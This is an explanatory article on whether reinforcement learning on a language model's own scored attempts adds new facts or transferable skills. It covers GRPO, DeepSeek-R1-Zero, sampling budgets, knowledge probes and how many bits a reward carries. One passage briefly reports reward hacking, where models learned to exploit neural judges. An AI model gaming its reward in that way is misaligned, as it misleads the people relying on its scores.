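# Whether reinforcement learning on a language model's own attempts adds knowledge or transferable skill

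## How training on a model's own attempts differs from training on human text

In reinforcement learning on a language model's own attempts, the model writes answers to problems, a program scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This follows a much longer stage of training on text from books and the web. Developers use it mainly for mathematics, programming and work with software tools, where a program can check the outcome, so nobody has to read every answer. Much of the skill of "reasoning models", which write out long working before they answer, appears after reinforcement learning. Researchers disagree on whether the model learns anything new from it.

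### Learning from text that someone else wrote

A language model takes a run of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, the weights. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, a program feeds the model documents and compares its prediction at each position with the token that really stands there. The optimiser tries to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

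$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here θ stands for the weights, T for the number of tokens in the document, x_t for the token at position t and x_{<t} for everything before it. The term π_θ(x_t | x_{<t}) is the probability the model gave to the token the author wrote. A token given a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one given a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. After each batch of documents, the optimiser adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss.

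In training on human text, every token is a target chosen by someone else, regardless of what the model would have predicted. If a chemistry textbook contains a word that the model gave a one-in-a-million chance, training still raises that word's probability, and pushes harder than it would for a word the model expected. This is how a model can learn a fact it had no trace of before. The targets are also dense, since a page of a thousand tokens provides a thousand of them.

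Pre-training gives a model little practice with its own mistakes. The model predicts each token from the author's preceding text, even where it predicted that text badly. It therefore trains on examples of recovery from an error only where an author wrote the recovery into the text.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose, typically questions paired with good answers. The model learns to reproduce each answer token by token.

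### One step of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model generates the text it is trained on. A trajectory is one complete attempt at a task, including the reasoning, any tool calls and the final answer. The base model is the model before reinforcement learning begins. When an automatic check scores the attempts, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines the check as a function that returns 1 if the final answer is exactly correct and 0 otherwise. Training aims to maximize the average score over the set of problems.

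Each step begins with the model writing a group of trajectories for a problem. It draws each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the attempts differ. The checker then scores each attempt, by comparing the final answer with the known one for a mathematics problem or by running the code against tests for a programming problem. The score doesn't depend on the reasoning, so a trajectory that reaches the right number through a bad argument scores 1, while a nearly perfect one with a mistake in its last line scores 0.

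The scores then have to become instructions for changing the weights, and for this the algorithm needs the advantage of each trajectory: how much better it did than one would have expected. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard algorithm, trains a second network to predict the expected score, and that network is usually about as large as the model itself. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, dropped the second network and used the average score of the group as the expectation. They called the algorithm Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Its advantage is

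$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where r_i is the score of the i-th trajectory, G is the number of trajectories in the group, and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores spread around their mean.

The last part of the step is the change to the weights. Its direction comes from the policy gradient, a formula that predates language models ("policy" is the field's word for whatever chooses the actions, here the language model). In the version that Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, give for a single question and answer, with o written for the trajectory, it runs:

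$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim D,\; o \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q)} \left[ \hat{A}(q, o)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q) \right]$$

J(θ) is the average score of a model with weights θ, and ∇_θ is the gradient, which lists how fast the quantity after it rises when each weight increases slightly. The model π_θ writes a trajectory o for a problem q from the collection D. The probability that it writes exactly that trajectory, π_θ(o | q), is the product of the probabilities of the trajectory's tokens, so log π_θ(o | q) is a sum over tokens. Â(q, o) is the estimated advantage, and 𝔼 is the average over problems and trajectories. The gradient is computed by finding the change in the weights that would make each trajectory more probable, multiplying that change by the trajectory's advantage, and averaging the results. Training on it makes trajectories with a positive advantage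 more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

The logarithm in this formula also appears in the loss for human text. Apart from scaling, training on a trajectory with an advantage of +1 changes the weights just as supervised fine-tuning would if a person had written the same words. Reinforcement learning differs in where the words come from and in the number that multiplies the logarithm.

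If a model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets two right, the mean score is 2/8 = 0.25. Each correct trajectory scores 0.75 above the mean and each wrong one 0.25 below it, so the standard deviation is √[(2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8] = 0.433. The correct trajectories get an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and the wrong ones −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. When scores come only at the end, GRPO gives every token in a trajectory the same advantage, even if the token belongs to a false start in a correct solution or a sound first step in a wrong one. This noise averages out only over many groups, because helpful steps appear more often in successful trajectories.

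The same arithmetic for other outcomes of eight attempts gives:

| Correct out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

A correct trajectory gets the largest advantage when it is the model's only success on a problem. Problems that the model solves about half the time still have the largest total effect on training, because four trajectories at +1.00 add up to more than one at +2.65.

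The top and bottom rows, where all eight attempts get the same score, matter most for what follows. If all eight fail, every score equals the mean, so the numerator and the standard deviation are both zero. To avoid dividing zero by zero, programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator, as in the description of GRPO in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). The advantages are then zero, and the scores don't change the model. The same happens if all eight succeed, when there is little left to learn, but a problem the model fails eight times may be exactly the kind the trainer wanted it to master.

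How often a group contains no correct attempt depends on its size. If the model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, a group of 8 contains no success 92% of the time, a group of 16 85% of the time, and a group of 64 53% of the time. This is one reason to sample many attempts per problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives another reason for the large groups usual in GRPO, which is that a trajectory's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others for the same problem. Plain GRPO has no built-in remedy for groups without a correct attempt, but trainers can add one.

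### What a real run looks like

The best-known run of this type produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to the company's report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems per training step. The run lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. Each attempt could be up to 32,768 tokens long at first and up to 65,536 after step 8,200. Its score was the sum of two equally weighted, rule-based parts, one for a correct result and one for putting the reasoning between the prescribed markers. DeepSeek's researchers avoided using neural networks to judge reasoning because they had seen models learn to exploit such judges, a failure known as reward hacking.

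The company's collection of reasoning problems for reinforcement learning held 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 competitive programming questions, 8,000 bugs to fix, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. The researchers left out mathematical proofs because a program could not easily tell a correct proof from a wrong one. The science questions had between four and eight options, so a blind guess would earn the full mark for correctness between an eighth and a quarter of the time.

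GRPO also has two mechanisms that limit how much the model changes. The first, clipping, limits how much an update can improve the training objective by changing a token's probability relative to the version of the model that generated it. Clipping is needed because trainers use each batch for several updates. DeepSeek generated 8,192 trajectories at a time and split them into 16 portions, so the model had already changed 15 times before it trained on the last portion. Training is on-policy when the trajectories come from the current version of the model, and by this definition most large runs are only approximately on-policy.

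A second brake penalises distance from a fixed reference model, and a coefficient (β) sets the penalty's strength. Shao and colleagues set β to 0.04. The R1-Zero researchers used 0.001 and also replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. This lets the model drift far from its starting point over a long run, so it is worth checking how much drift a run allowed before using it to draw conclusions about what reinforcement learning can or cannot add.

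### What changes when the model writes the text

Training on human text makes every token the author wrote a target, even if the model gives it a low probability, whereas reinforcement learning can reward a token only after the model produces it. If the model did not change during training, a solution that the base model writes once in a billion attempts would almost certainly not appear among 5.3 million trajectories. This is the simplest argument that reinforcement learning can only rearrange what the base model already contains.

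But the model changes during training. An update that makes one trajectory more likely also affects many others, and the next group of attempts is sampled from the updated model. A habit that was rare at the start, such as checking an intermediate result, can become common after a few hundred steps, and the model can then sample trajectories that build on that habit. A fixed collection of text, by contrast, stays the same as the model improves. The policy-gradient formula describes how the model learns from what it samples at each step, but the formula alone does not determine how far many such steps can take the model.

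Mistakes also play a different role. In pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, a false statement in the data is a target like any other. In reinforcement learning, a wrong answer can receive a negative advantage, which makes that text less likely. In the worked example above, six of the eight trajectories were wrong, and all six changed the weights. But a negative advantage doesn't specify a replacement, so the probability removed from the text goes to whatever else the model was inclined to write.

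Outside information still enters training, but in more limited ways. Somebody has to choose the problems and supply the known answers or tests, which Yang and colleagues count as human influence even when no person judges any trajectory. The problem is part of the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict it. In ordinary RLVR, the model never receives the known answer, only a pass-or-fail score for its own answer, which carries at most one bit of information per trajectory.

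Tools can give a model facts that its weights do not hold. For example, a model that runs a search partway through a trajectory can read and use the results. Yang and colleagues treat this text as an observation returned by the environment, separate from the model's actions. The policy gradient changes the probability of actions, so rewarding a successful search makes the model more likely to search that way and use what it finds. The model may or may not be able to state those facts later without the search engine.

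### Methods that lie in between

Several common training methods share features of both supervised fine-tuning and GRPO. Shao and colleagues observe that all of these methods, including supervised fine-tuning and GRPO themselves, multiply the gradient of the log-probability of some text by a coefficient. The methods differ in where the text comes from and what the coefficient is.

Rejection fine-tuning samples trajectories from the model, discards those that fail the check, and applies supervised fine-tuning to the rest. Correct trajectories get a coefficient of 1 and wrong ones 0. Usually, all the trajectories come from the initial model. In an online form, which Shao and colleagues also tested, the current model generates new trajectories throughout training. Distillation is supervised fine-tuning on trajectories from a stronger model. Shao and colleagues do not list it, but it fits easily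 into their framework, with the same coefficient as supervised fine-tuning but text from another model instead of people.

| Method | Who writes the text | Coefficient if correct | Coefficient if wrong | Text changes as the model changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Usually people | 1 | 1, if an error is in the data | No |
| Distillation | A stronger model | 1 | 0 if filtered out, otherwise 1 | No |
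| Rejection fine-tuning | The model at the start | 1 | 0 | No |
| Online rejection fine-tuning | The current model | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| GRPO | The current model | Positive advantage | Negative advantage | Yes |

Distillation differs from training on a model's own attempts because it can train the model on reasoning it would never have produced, with a target at every token, much as training on a textbook does. A gain after distillation is therefore no evidence about what a model can learn from its own attempts, even though both methods use machine-written trajectories and people easily lump them together as "synthetic data".

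Shao and colleagues compared some of these methods on a model with 1.3 billion weights and two mathematics benchmarks. Online rejection fine-tuning performed about as well as the ordinary form early in training and clearly better later, which they attribute to the growing difference between the current model and the one that generated the stored text. GRPO did better still, which they attribute to its penalising wrong answers and reinforcing different answers by different amounts. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mistakes, because their GRPO runs used graded scores from a trained reward model while online rejection fine-tuning used a plain rule for correctness. The comparison between fresh and stored text is cleaner, since both forms of rejection fine-tuning used the same coefficient. Both results come from a model that is very small by present standards.

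### From STaR to training with tools

Researchers trained models on their own correct answers before GRPO existed. In 2022, Eric Zelikman and colleagues described STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner, which repeats rejection fine-tuning over several rounds. In each round, the model wrote out reasoning for a set of questions, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the reasoning that ended in the right answer. When the model got a question wrong, they showed it the correct answer and had it write a justification, which they added to the training data.

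DeepSeek's release of R1-Zero and R1 in January 2025 brought a technical question into public dispute. To train R1-Zero, the researchers applied GRPO directly to the pre-trained model DeepSeek-V3-Base, with no supervised fine-tuning first. During training, its average score in a single attempt (pass@1) on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, it began to re-examine its own steps, and at one stage its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version of the work published in *Nature*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) argued that human examples cap what a model can achieve because the model copies human ways of thinking, while reinforcement learning leaves it free to find better ones.

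*DeepSeek-R1* also contains evidence for a more modest reading. DeepSeek-V3-Base had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, including a great deal of mathematics and code. The paper notes that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the "human text" of pre-training was already partly machine text. According to the paper, this exposure enabled the base model to produce plausible candidate solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out and strengthen the good ones. A jump from 15.6% to 77.9% fits either reading, because an average over single attempts does not show whether the base model could never solve the newly solved problems or could solve them only some of the time.

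R1, the model that the public used, is a poorer test than R1-Zero of what reinforcement learning adds, because its training also included two rounds of supervised fine-tuning. Its makers first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples built from R1-Zero's correct trajectories and rewritten by people and another model. After a round of reinforcement learning, they selected good trajectories, mixed them with other material and fine-tuned again, on about 800,000 samples according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated. Finally, they ran a second round of reinforcement learning.

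R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator. Other groups soon applied the method to settings where the model acts and gets a result back. *DeepDiver* (2025) applied GRPO to searching the open web. SWE-RL, described in *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), applied it to repairing software, with a simple rule that compared the model's patch with the known correct one. In *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), the model calls tools while solving mathematics problems, and a rule-based check scores the result. Yang and colleagues treat a single question and answer as the special case in which the model acts once. When the model acts many times, its early actions determine what it sees later, and it is harder to work out which actions led to the reward.

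Guo and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can let a model develop ways of reasoning it could not have learned by imitating people, given hard problems, a reliable way to check answers and enough computing power. Yue and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning, as currently practised, makes a model more reliable at finding solutions its base model could already reach, but adds no fundamentally new ones.

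## What would count as new knowledge or a new skill

Guo and colleagues and Yue and colleagues could both be right about the same training run, because "new" has several meanings. It can mean that the weights hold a fact they previously lacked, or that the model can carry out a procedure it previously could not. It can also mean only that a success once too rare for anyone to see has become common. An experiment that settles one of these claims may not settle the others.

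### Facts and procedures

Philosophers distinguish knowing that something is the case, such as that Paris is the capital of France, from knowing how to do something, such as swim. Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that knowing how does not reduce to knowing that, a position called anti-intellectualism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives one reading of his argument: if every intelligent action required first contemplating a relevant fact, then contemplating, which can also be done well or badly, would require an earlier act of contemplation, and so on without end. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended the opposite view in 2001, which started the present debate, according to Navarro's *Knowing how to* (2021).

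Here, knowledge means information about particular facts held in a model's weights, and a skill is a procedure that works on inputs the model has not seen. They differ in how widely the learning applies. Learning who wrote one obscure novel does not help a model name the author of another, but a model that learns long division can divide numbers it did not see in training. The basic test of a skill is therefore whether it works on new inputs.

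Knowledge and skill can be hard to tell apart in a language model. A correct answer to 7 × 8 could come from a stored multiplication table or from a calculation, and the answer alone does not show which. There are about 810 billion ordered pairs of six-digit numbers, far more than the training text could plausibly list, so correct products for randomly chosen pairs suggest that the model is using a procedure.

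Recalling a fact can also take a procedure, such as a search through related facts, even when the question involves no chain of logic. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that can run with or without written reasoning, to name the tenth King of Nepal. Without reasoning, it gave a wrong name. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one, Birendra. The researchers then took the facts from that reasoning, removed any that gave the answer away, and supplied the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. It again answered correctly, but when given meaningless filler instead, it named the seventh king.

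Medical codes give a clearer example. In ICD-9-CM, a classification of diagnoses and procedures, code 57.95 means replacement of an indwelling urinary catheter. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues, 2025) describes a reasoning model that found the code's meaning by working down the hierarchy, from chapter 11 to the codes between 57.0 and 57.99 and then to the single procedure. A model that tried to recall the description directly got it wrong. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) treats any reasoning that helps a model recall a fact as the right reasoning for that purpose, even if it isn't logical.

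Better answers to factual questions after reinforcement learning therefore don't show that the model gained new facts, because it may have learned to search its existing knowledge better. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) partly controls for this in its main setting by instructing the model to answer with a single name and no intermediate steps. Any gain that remains cannot depend on listing kings or working down a hierarchy in writing.

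### Stored facts and retrievable facts

A model's weights can contain a fact that the model fails to state. To measure this, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, pair each correct answer to a question with each plausible wrong one. For a given method of scoring answers, they define the model's knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of writing that answer. The internal score comes from a probe, a simple classifier that the researchers trained to predict correctness from the activity inside the network.

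A question about which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus, illustrates the difference. Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, gave a probability of 0.76 to BMW, which makes an engine called B58, and almost none to the reference answer, Volvo Buses. Pairing each of the two correct candidate answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The model's probability of writing each answer ranks three of the pairs correctly, and the probe ranks all eight correctly.

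The full experiment covered three models with 7 to 9 billion weights and about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the right answer by hand if it was not among them. On average, the probe found 40% more knowledge than any external score, though the gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts.

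That last figure needs careful reading because picking an answer from a list is easier than producing it, and where the samples contained only a few different wrong answers, the right one would sometimes rank first by chance. Gekhman and colleagues also warn that a single mislabelled candidate can make a perfect ranking count as imperfect, or the reverse. The probe shows that the network holds information separating right answers from wrong ones, but not whether the model could be trained to use it.

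Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* without looking inside the network, so they could test commercial models too. They count a fact as encoded if the model can supply it after reading the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. They count it as known only if the model answers each of four questions about it correctly more than half the time, with two questions in each direction. For example, a model might be able to say where the band Oasis played its first gig, but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

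By these tests, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of 2,150 facts but could not directly recall roughly a quarter to a third of them. Some of that gap comes from the definitions, because a fact counts as encoded if the model passes one of two tasks, but as known only if it passes all four. This difference does not explain why reasoning helped much more with encoded facts than with others. In models built to reason before answering, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, and at most about a fifth of those that were not encoded.

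These findings complicate the use of sampling to decide what a base model knows. Suppose reinforcement learning leads a model to state one of the facts that Gekhman and colleagues never saw in 1,000 samples. Sampling the base model would suggest that training added the fact, while the probe would suggest that the model already had it.

### Why "the base model could already do it" needs a budget

Procedures raise a similar difficulty. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score z, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

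$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A language model computes token probabilities with exponentials, which are never zero, so every token, and therefore every finite string of tokens, has a probability above zero. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that training can raise a solution's probability from negligible to high enough to sample in practice, without changing which strings are possible in this strict sense.

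If a model can do anything it has a nonzero chance of producing, then every language model, even an untrained one, can already do everything. A network that spread its probability evenly over 100,000 tokens would write a particular 500-token proof once in 10^2,500 attempts on average. The claim that the base model could already do something is therefore informative only if it includes a limit on the number of attempts.

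Wu and colleagues set the limit by calling a question accessible to a model if the probability that one attempt passes the check exceeds a chosen threshold. This definition adds up the probability of all correct solutions, so it doesn't count replacing trial and error with an elegant method as a gain on a question the model could already solve. Sampling settings also matter, because many programs discard unlikely tokens before drawing one, which reduces the probability of those tokens to exactly zero.

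In an experiment, the threshold becomes a number of attempts, k. A model that fails all k attempts may still be able to succeed. The rule of three, a statistical rule of thumb, puts its success rate below about 3/k with 95% confidence. That upper limit is about 2.3% after 128 failed attempts and 0.04% after 8,192.

The fair value of k, the number of attempts per question, depends on the purpose of the claim. Someone who will use the model once per question cares about k = 1. A user with a program that can pick out a correct answer might make eight attempts, or a few hundred if the answer is valuable. If the base model needs more attempts than that, its eventual success is of little practical use.

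To judge whether training discovered anything, it makes more sense to compare k with the number of attempts per problem during training. R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts, spread evenly over the 88,000 problems in DeepSeek's collection, would come to about 60 per problem. If the base model would have solved a training problem within 60 attempts, training produced no answer to it that plain sampling would have missed. The comparison is rough because the model carries over what it learns from one problem to the next during training, but not during plain sampling. A test on new problems should detect the benefit of that learning. If the base model needs thousands of attempts to match one attempt by the trained model, its eventual success doesn't show that training taught nothing.

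When k, the number of attempts, is very large, a model can also succeed by luck. Sixteen random guesses at a question with four options will include the right one 99% of the time. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses will include the right one 63% of the time. Wu and colleagues used 4,096 or 8,192 attempts for most of their mathematics comparisons. A base model that succeeds with that many attempts may have reached the right answer by chance, despite faulty reasoning.

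No single value of k suits all these purposes, so a useful comparison includes results at several values, using the same ones for both models. Even then, the models may use different amounts of computing power, because reinforcement learning often makes answers longer.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes judging what a model can reach within a training budget instead of a sampling budget. It defines reachability relative to a starting model, a performance measure, a limit on training, and a set of permitted training procedures, including what information they may use. One such procedure is reinforcement learning with random rewards, which carry no information about which answers are correct. If a model reaches a given score this way, it cannot have learned the answers from the rewards. Selecting the best of many trained versions by test score would reintroduce information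 about the correct answers, so the paper also bounds how much this selection can contribute.

### Three definitions of a new ability

Most researchers who set a sampling budget of k attempts count a problem as newly solved if the trained model solves it within that budget and the base model does not. Wu and colleagues sort questions by whether both models solve them, only the trained model does, only the base model does, or neither does. This shows changes that totals can hide. In one of their comparisons, each model solved 12 questions, but only 10 of these were the same.

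Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define elicitation as training that makes behaviour more frequent when the model could already produce it within a finite budget, and creation as training that brings new behaviour within reach. Making rare answers more common therefore counts as elicitation if they already turn up under repeated sampling. Li and Liu think creation usually involves a barrier, a series of unlikely intermediate steps that ordinary sampling rarely gets through. They expect rewards to get a model past this barrier mainly when combined with search, tools or credit for partial progress.

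Their argument starts from the penalty that keeps a model close to its reference. If training reached the ideal balance between reward and penalty, the odds between two answers a and b would become

$$\frac{q(a)}{q(b)} = \frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(b)} \, e^{(R_a - R_b)/\beta}$$

where p₀ is the probability under the base model, q the probability after training, R the reward and β the strength of the penalty. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β at the 0.04 that Shao and colleagues used, the odds grow by a factor of e²⁵, or about 72 billion. An answer with a starting chance of one in a billion would end up about 72 times as likely as the wrong answer that used to dominate. Real runs only approximate this ideal, but the sum suggests that a penalty of that size is a smaller obstacle than sampling such an answer in the first place.

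Other researchers treat a large enough gain in reliability as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts a problem as beyond a model if its success rate is below about 2.3%, the upper bound implied by 128 attempts without a success, and as feasible if the rate is at least 12.5%, or one success in eight. A model that gets each of five independent steps right 30% of the time completes the chain 0.3⁵ = 0.24% of the time. If training raises each step to 70%, the model completes the chain 0.7⁵ = 17% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this a new capability, although training has only made existing steps more reliable.

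However, the label depends on how many attempts are allowed. At a success rate of 0.24%, 128 attempts would include at least one correct answer 27% of the time, and 2,048 attempts would do so 99% of the time. Wu and colleagues found such a case in a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles. The trained model solved 96% in one attempt and the base model 12%, but both solved all of them with 2,048 attempts. By their definition, training had preserved access to the answers and added none, despite the large gain in first-attempt accuracy.

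Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, define a new skill as a novel reasoning strategy that systematically combines existing abilities to solve problems the model could not solve before. An atomic skill is a single operation that cannot be broken down further, and a compositional skill chains several atomic skills. Their experiments used invented text-editing functions so they could control which operations the model had learned before reinforcement learning.

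Yuan and colleagues object to judging skills by coverage on ordinary benchmarks. If a benchmark mixes problems the base model can already solve with problems that need a new combination of skills, a change in the average may reflect only that familiar answers have become more frequent. They call this the "reranking illusion". Their own definition is also hard to apply, because outside an invented task it is hard to establish which atomic skills a model had, and because someone must choose how many failed attempts make a problem "previously unsolvable".

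### One run, several verdicts

Suppose a base model can convert a time between time zones, add a duration to it, and work out the weekday, and it gets each step right 90% of the time when asked for that step alone. When a problem requires all three in a row, the model usually stops too early and succeeds in one attempt out of 1,000. After reinforcement learning on such problems, it succeeds 70% of the time, close to the 73% expected from three steps at 90% each. It also solves 60% of four-step problems, although it trained only on three-step problems.

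With k = 128, the base model would fail every attempt on about 88 of 100 three-step problems, so most of the trained model's successes would count as new. But with k = 8,192, the base model would solve nearly all of them, and the same successes would count as sharpening. The ability is new under Wang and colleagues' reliability thresholds, because the success rate rose from 0.1% to 70%. It is also new under Yuan and colleagues' definition, if a problem counts as previously unsolvable when the base model fails it in a modest number of attempts. No fact is new under any of these definitions, because the model already had the time-zone differences and the calendar rules.

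If the trained model had failed on four-step problems but had the same results on three-step problems, the case for a general skill of combining steps would be much weaker, because the model might have learned only a fixed routine for three steps. The four-step result is therefore better evidence of what the model learned than the base model's rare successes at k = 8,192 are.

### Matching claims to tests

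The table applies when the experimenter fixes the number of attempts, the sampling settings and how attempts are checked before comparing the base model with the trained one.

| Claim | Test that bears on it | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts added | Ask both models about the facts in several forms, including the original context and multiple choice, with search tools off. Probe the base model where its weights are available. | The base model already reproduces or recognises the facts, or the trained model cannot state them without tools. |
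| Recall improved | Use facts that the base model encodes but fails to state, and keep them out of training. Test with and without written reasoning. | The trained model states no more of these facts than before, or gains just as much on facts the base model does not encode, which points to guessing or leaked answers. |
| Skill sharpened | Compare success on each problem at one attempt and at a large, stated k. | Single-attempt success does not rise, or much of the gain falls on problems that the base model never solves at that k. |
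| Skill added | Use unfamiliar tasks built from operations the base model can do, with new inputs and longer combinations than in training. | The base model solves them within the stated k, or the gain disappears on new inputs or longer combinations. |
| Skill transfers | Test on a kind of task left out of training, and compare with a better prompt for the base model and with a run on random rewards. | The other tasks show no gain, or the better prompt or random rewards produce the same gain. |

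## How much information a reward can put into a model

A pass-or-fail score carries very little information, which limits how much a model can learn from it. People often infer too much from this limit when they argue, without experiments, that reinforcement learning adds little. A small amount of information can change a model's behaviour a great deal.

### Counting the bits in a score

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Learning that an event of probability p has happened gives log₂(1/p) bits, so a surprising event is worth more than an expected one. A pass-or-fail score has two possible outcomes, and averaging over them gives its entropy:

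$$H(p) = p \log_2 \frac{1}{p} + (1-p) \log_2 \frac{1}{1-p}$$

When the model's success rate on the problem, p, is 50%, each score carries one bit. At 1%, a pass carries 6.6 bits, but 99 attempts in 100 fail, and each failure carries only 0.014 bits because it is expected. The average is about 0.08 bits per attempt.

A teacher who supplies the answer provides log₂(1/p) bits every time, if only one answer is correct:

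| Model's success rate | Average bits from a pass-or-fail score | Bits from being given the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 10 |
| One in a million | 0.00002 | 20 |

As problems get harder for the model, a given answer has more to teach and a score has less.

Supervised text provides a target at every token. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) puts a language model's usual loss at about one bit per token, so a thousand tokens of text contain roughly a thousand bits the model could not predict. A thousand-token attempt with a score at the end provides at most one bit.

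The same article adds up the bits for a whole run. With 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 attempts at each, the scores carry at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts come to at most 5.3 million bits, about two-thirds of a megabyte. At one bit per token, the 14.8 trillion tokens used to pretrain its base model would come to nearly two terabytes, almost three million times as much.

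These ceilings are too high if each problem has only one right answer. The scores of 32 attempts can then show only which of the proposed answers is right, or that none is. That allows at most 33 outcomes, which is about 5 bits (log₂ 33) rather than 32, so the 10,000 problems would yield about 50,000 bits. More attempts cannot raise the total indefinitely, because scores that depend only on the final answer cannot reveal more than the answer key contains. A whole-number answer between 0 and 999 holds at most 10 bits, however often the model tries the problem.

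### Learning a fact by guessing

Suppose a model has to learn the year of an obscure event and assigns equal probability to each of 1,000 years. Identifying the year takes about 10 bits of information (log₂ 1,000), which a single sentence in a history book can supply.

A pass-or-fail check on the model's first guess yields 0.011 bits on average. A guesser who never repeated a wrong year would need about 500 guesses to find the right one. A language model usually needs more, because it samples each attempt independently and may repeat earlier mistakes. It would need 1,000 attempts on average. Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from a group without a success, and a group of 16 attempts would contain the right year only 1.6% of the time. The model would need about 63 groups on average to get one it could learn from.

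The 320,000 bits in the example above could encode 32,000 such facts. But 320,000 blind attempts would produce only about 320 right answers, so the practical limit on learning facts this way is about a hundred times lower than the limit set by the number of bits.

Guessing works much better when the model has already narrowed the options. If it assigns similar probabilities to two years, a few scored attempts can identify the correct one. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve factual answers within the limit on how much information a reward provides, especially where the model had already partly learned the answers.

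### What the limit covers

Thinking Machines Lab gives a short proof that one attempt carries no more information than its score. In a policy-gradient update, the change to the weights is G = S × A. S is the direction that would make the attempt more likely, and A is the advantage. The model wrote the attempt without seeing the answer key, so S reveals nothing about the scoring rule R that earlier training had not already revealed. Only A depends on R. It follows that

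$$I(G; R \mid h) \;\le\; I(A; R \mid S, h) \;\le\; H(A)$$

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another, and h is the history of training so far. S may have billions of entries, but multiplying them all by a single number adds no more information than that number holds.

An attempt of several thousand tokens involves thousands of random choices. These choices carry no information about the task until a score shows that a particular series of them led to success. Rejection fine-tuning has a target at every token, but it is still subject to the limit because the model wrote those targets itself and the check contributed only the decision to keep them.

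The proof covers what can be learned about the scoring rule from scores. Outside information can also reach the update through the attempt itself, because the problem text shapes what the model writes. If the model copies a search result into its reasoning, training can reinforce the copied words, including facts that no score could have conveyed.

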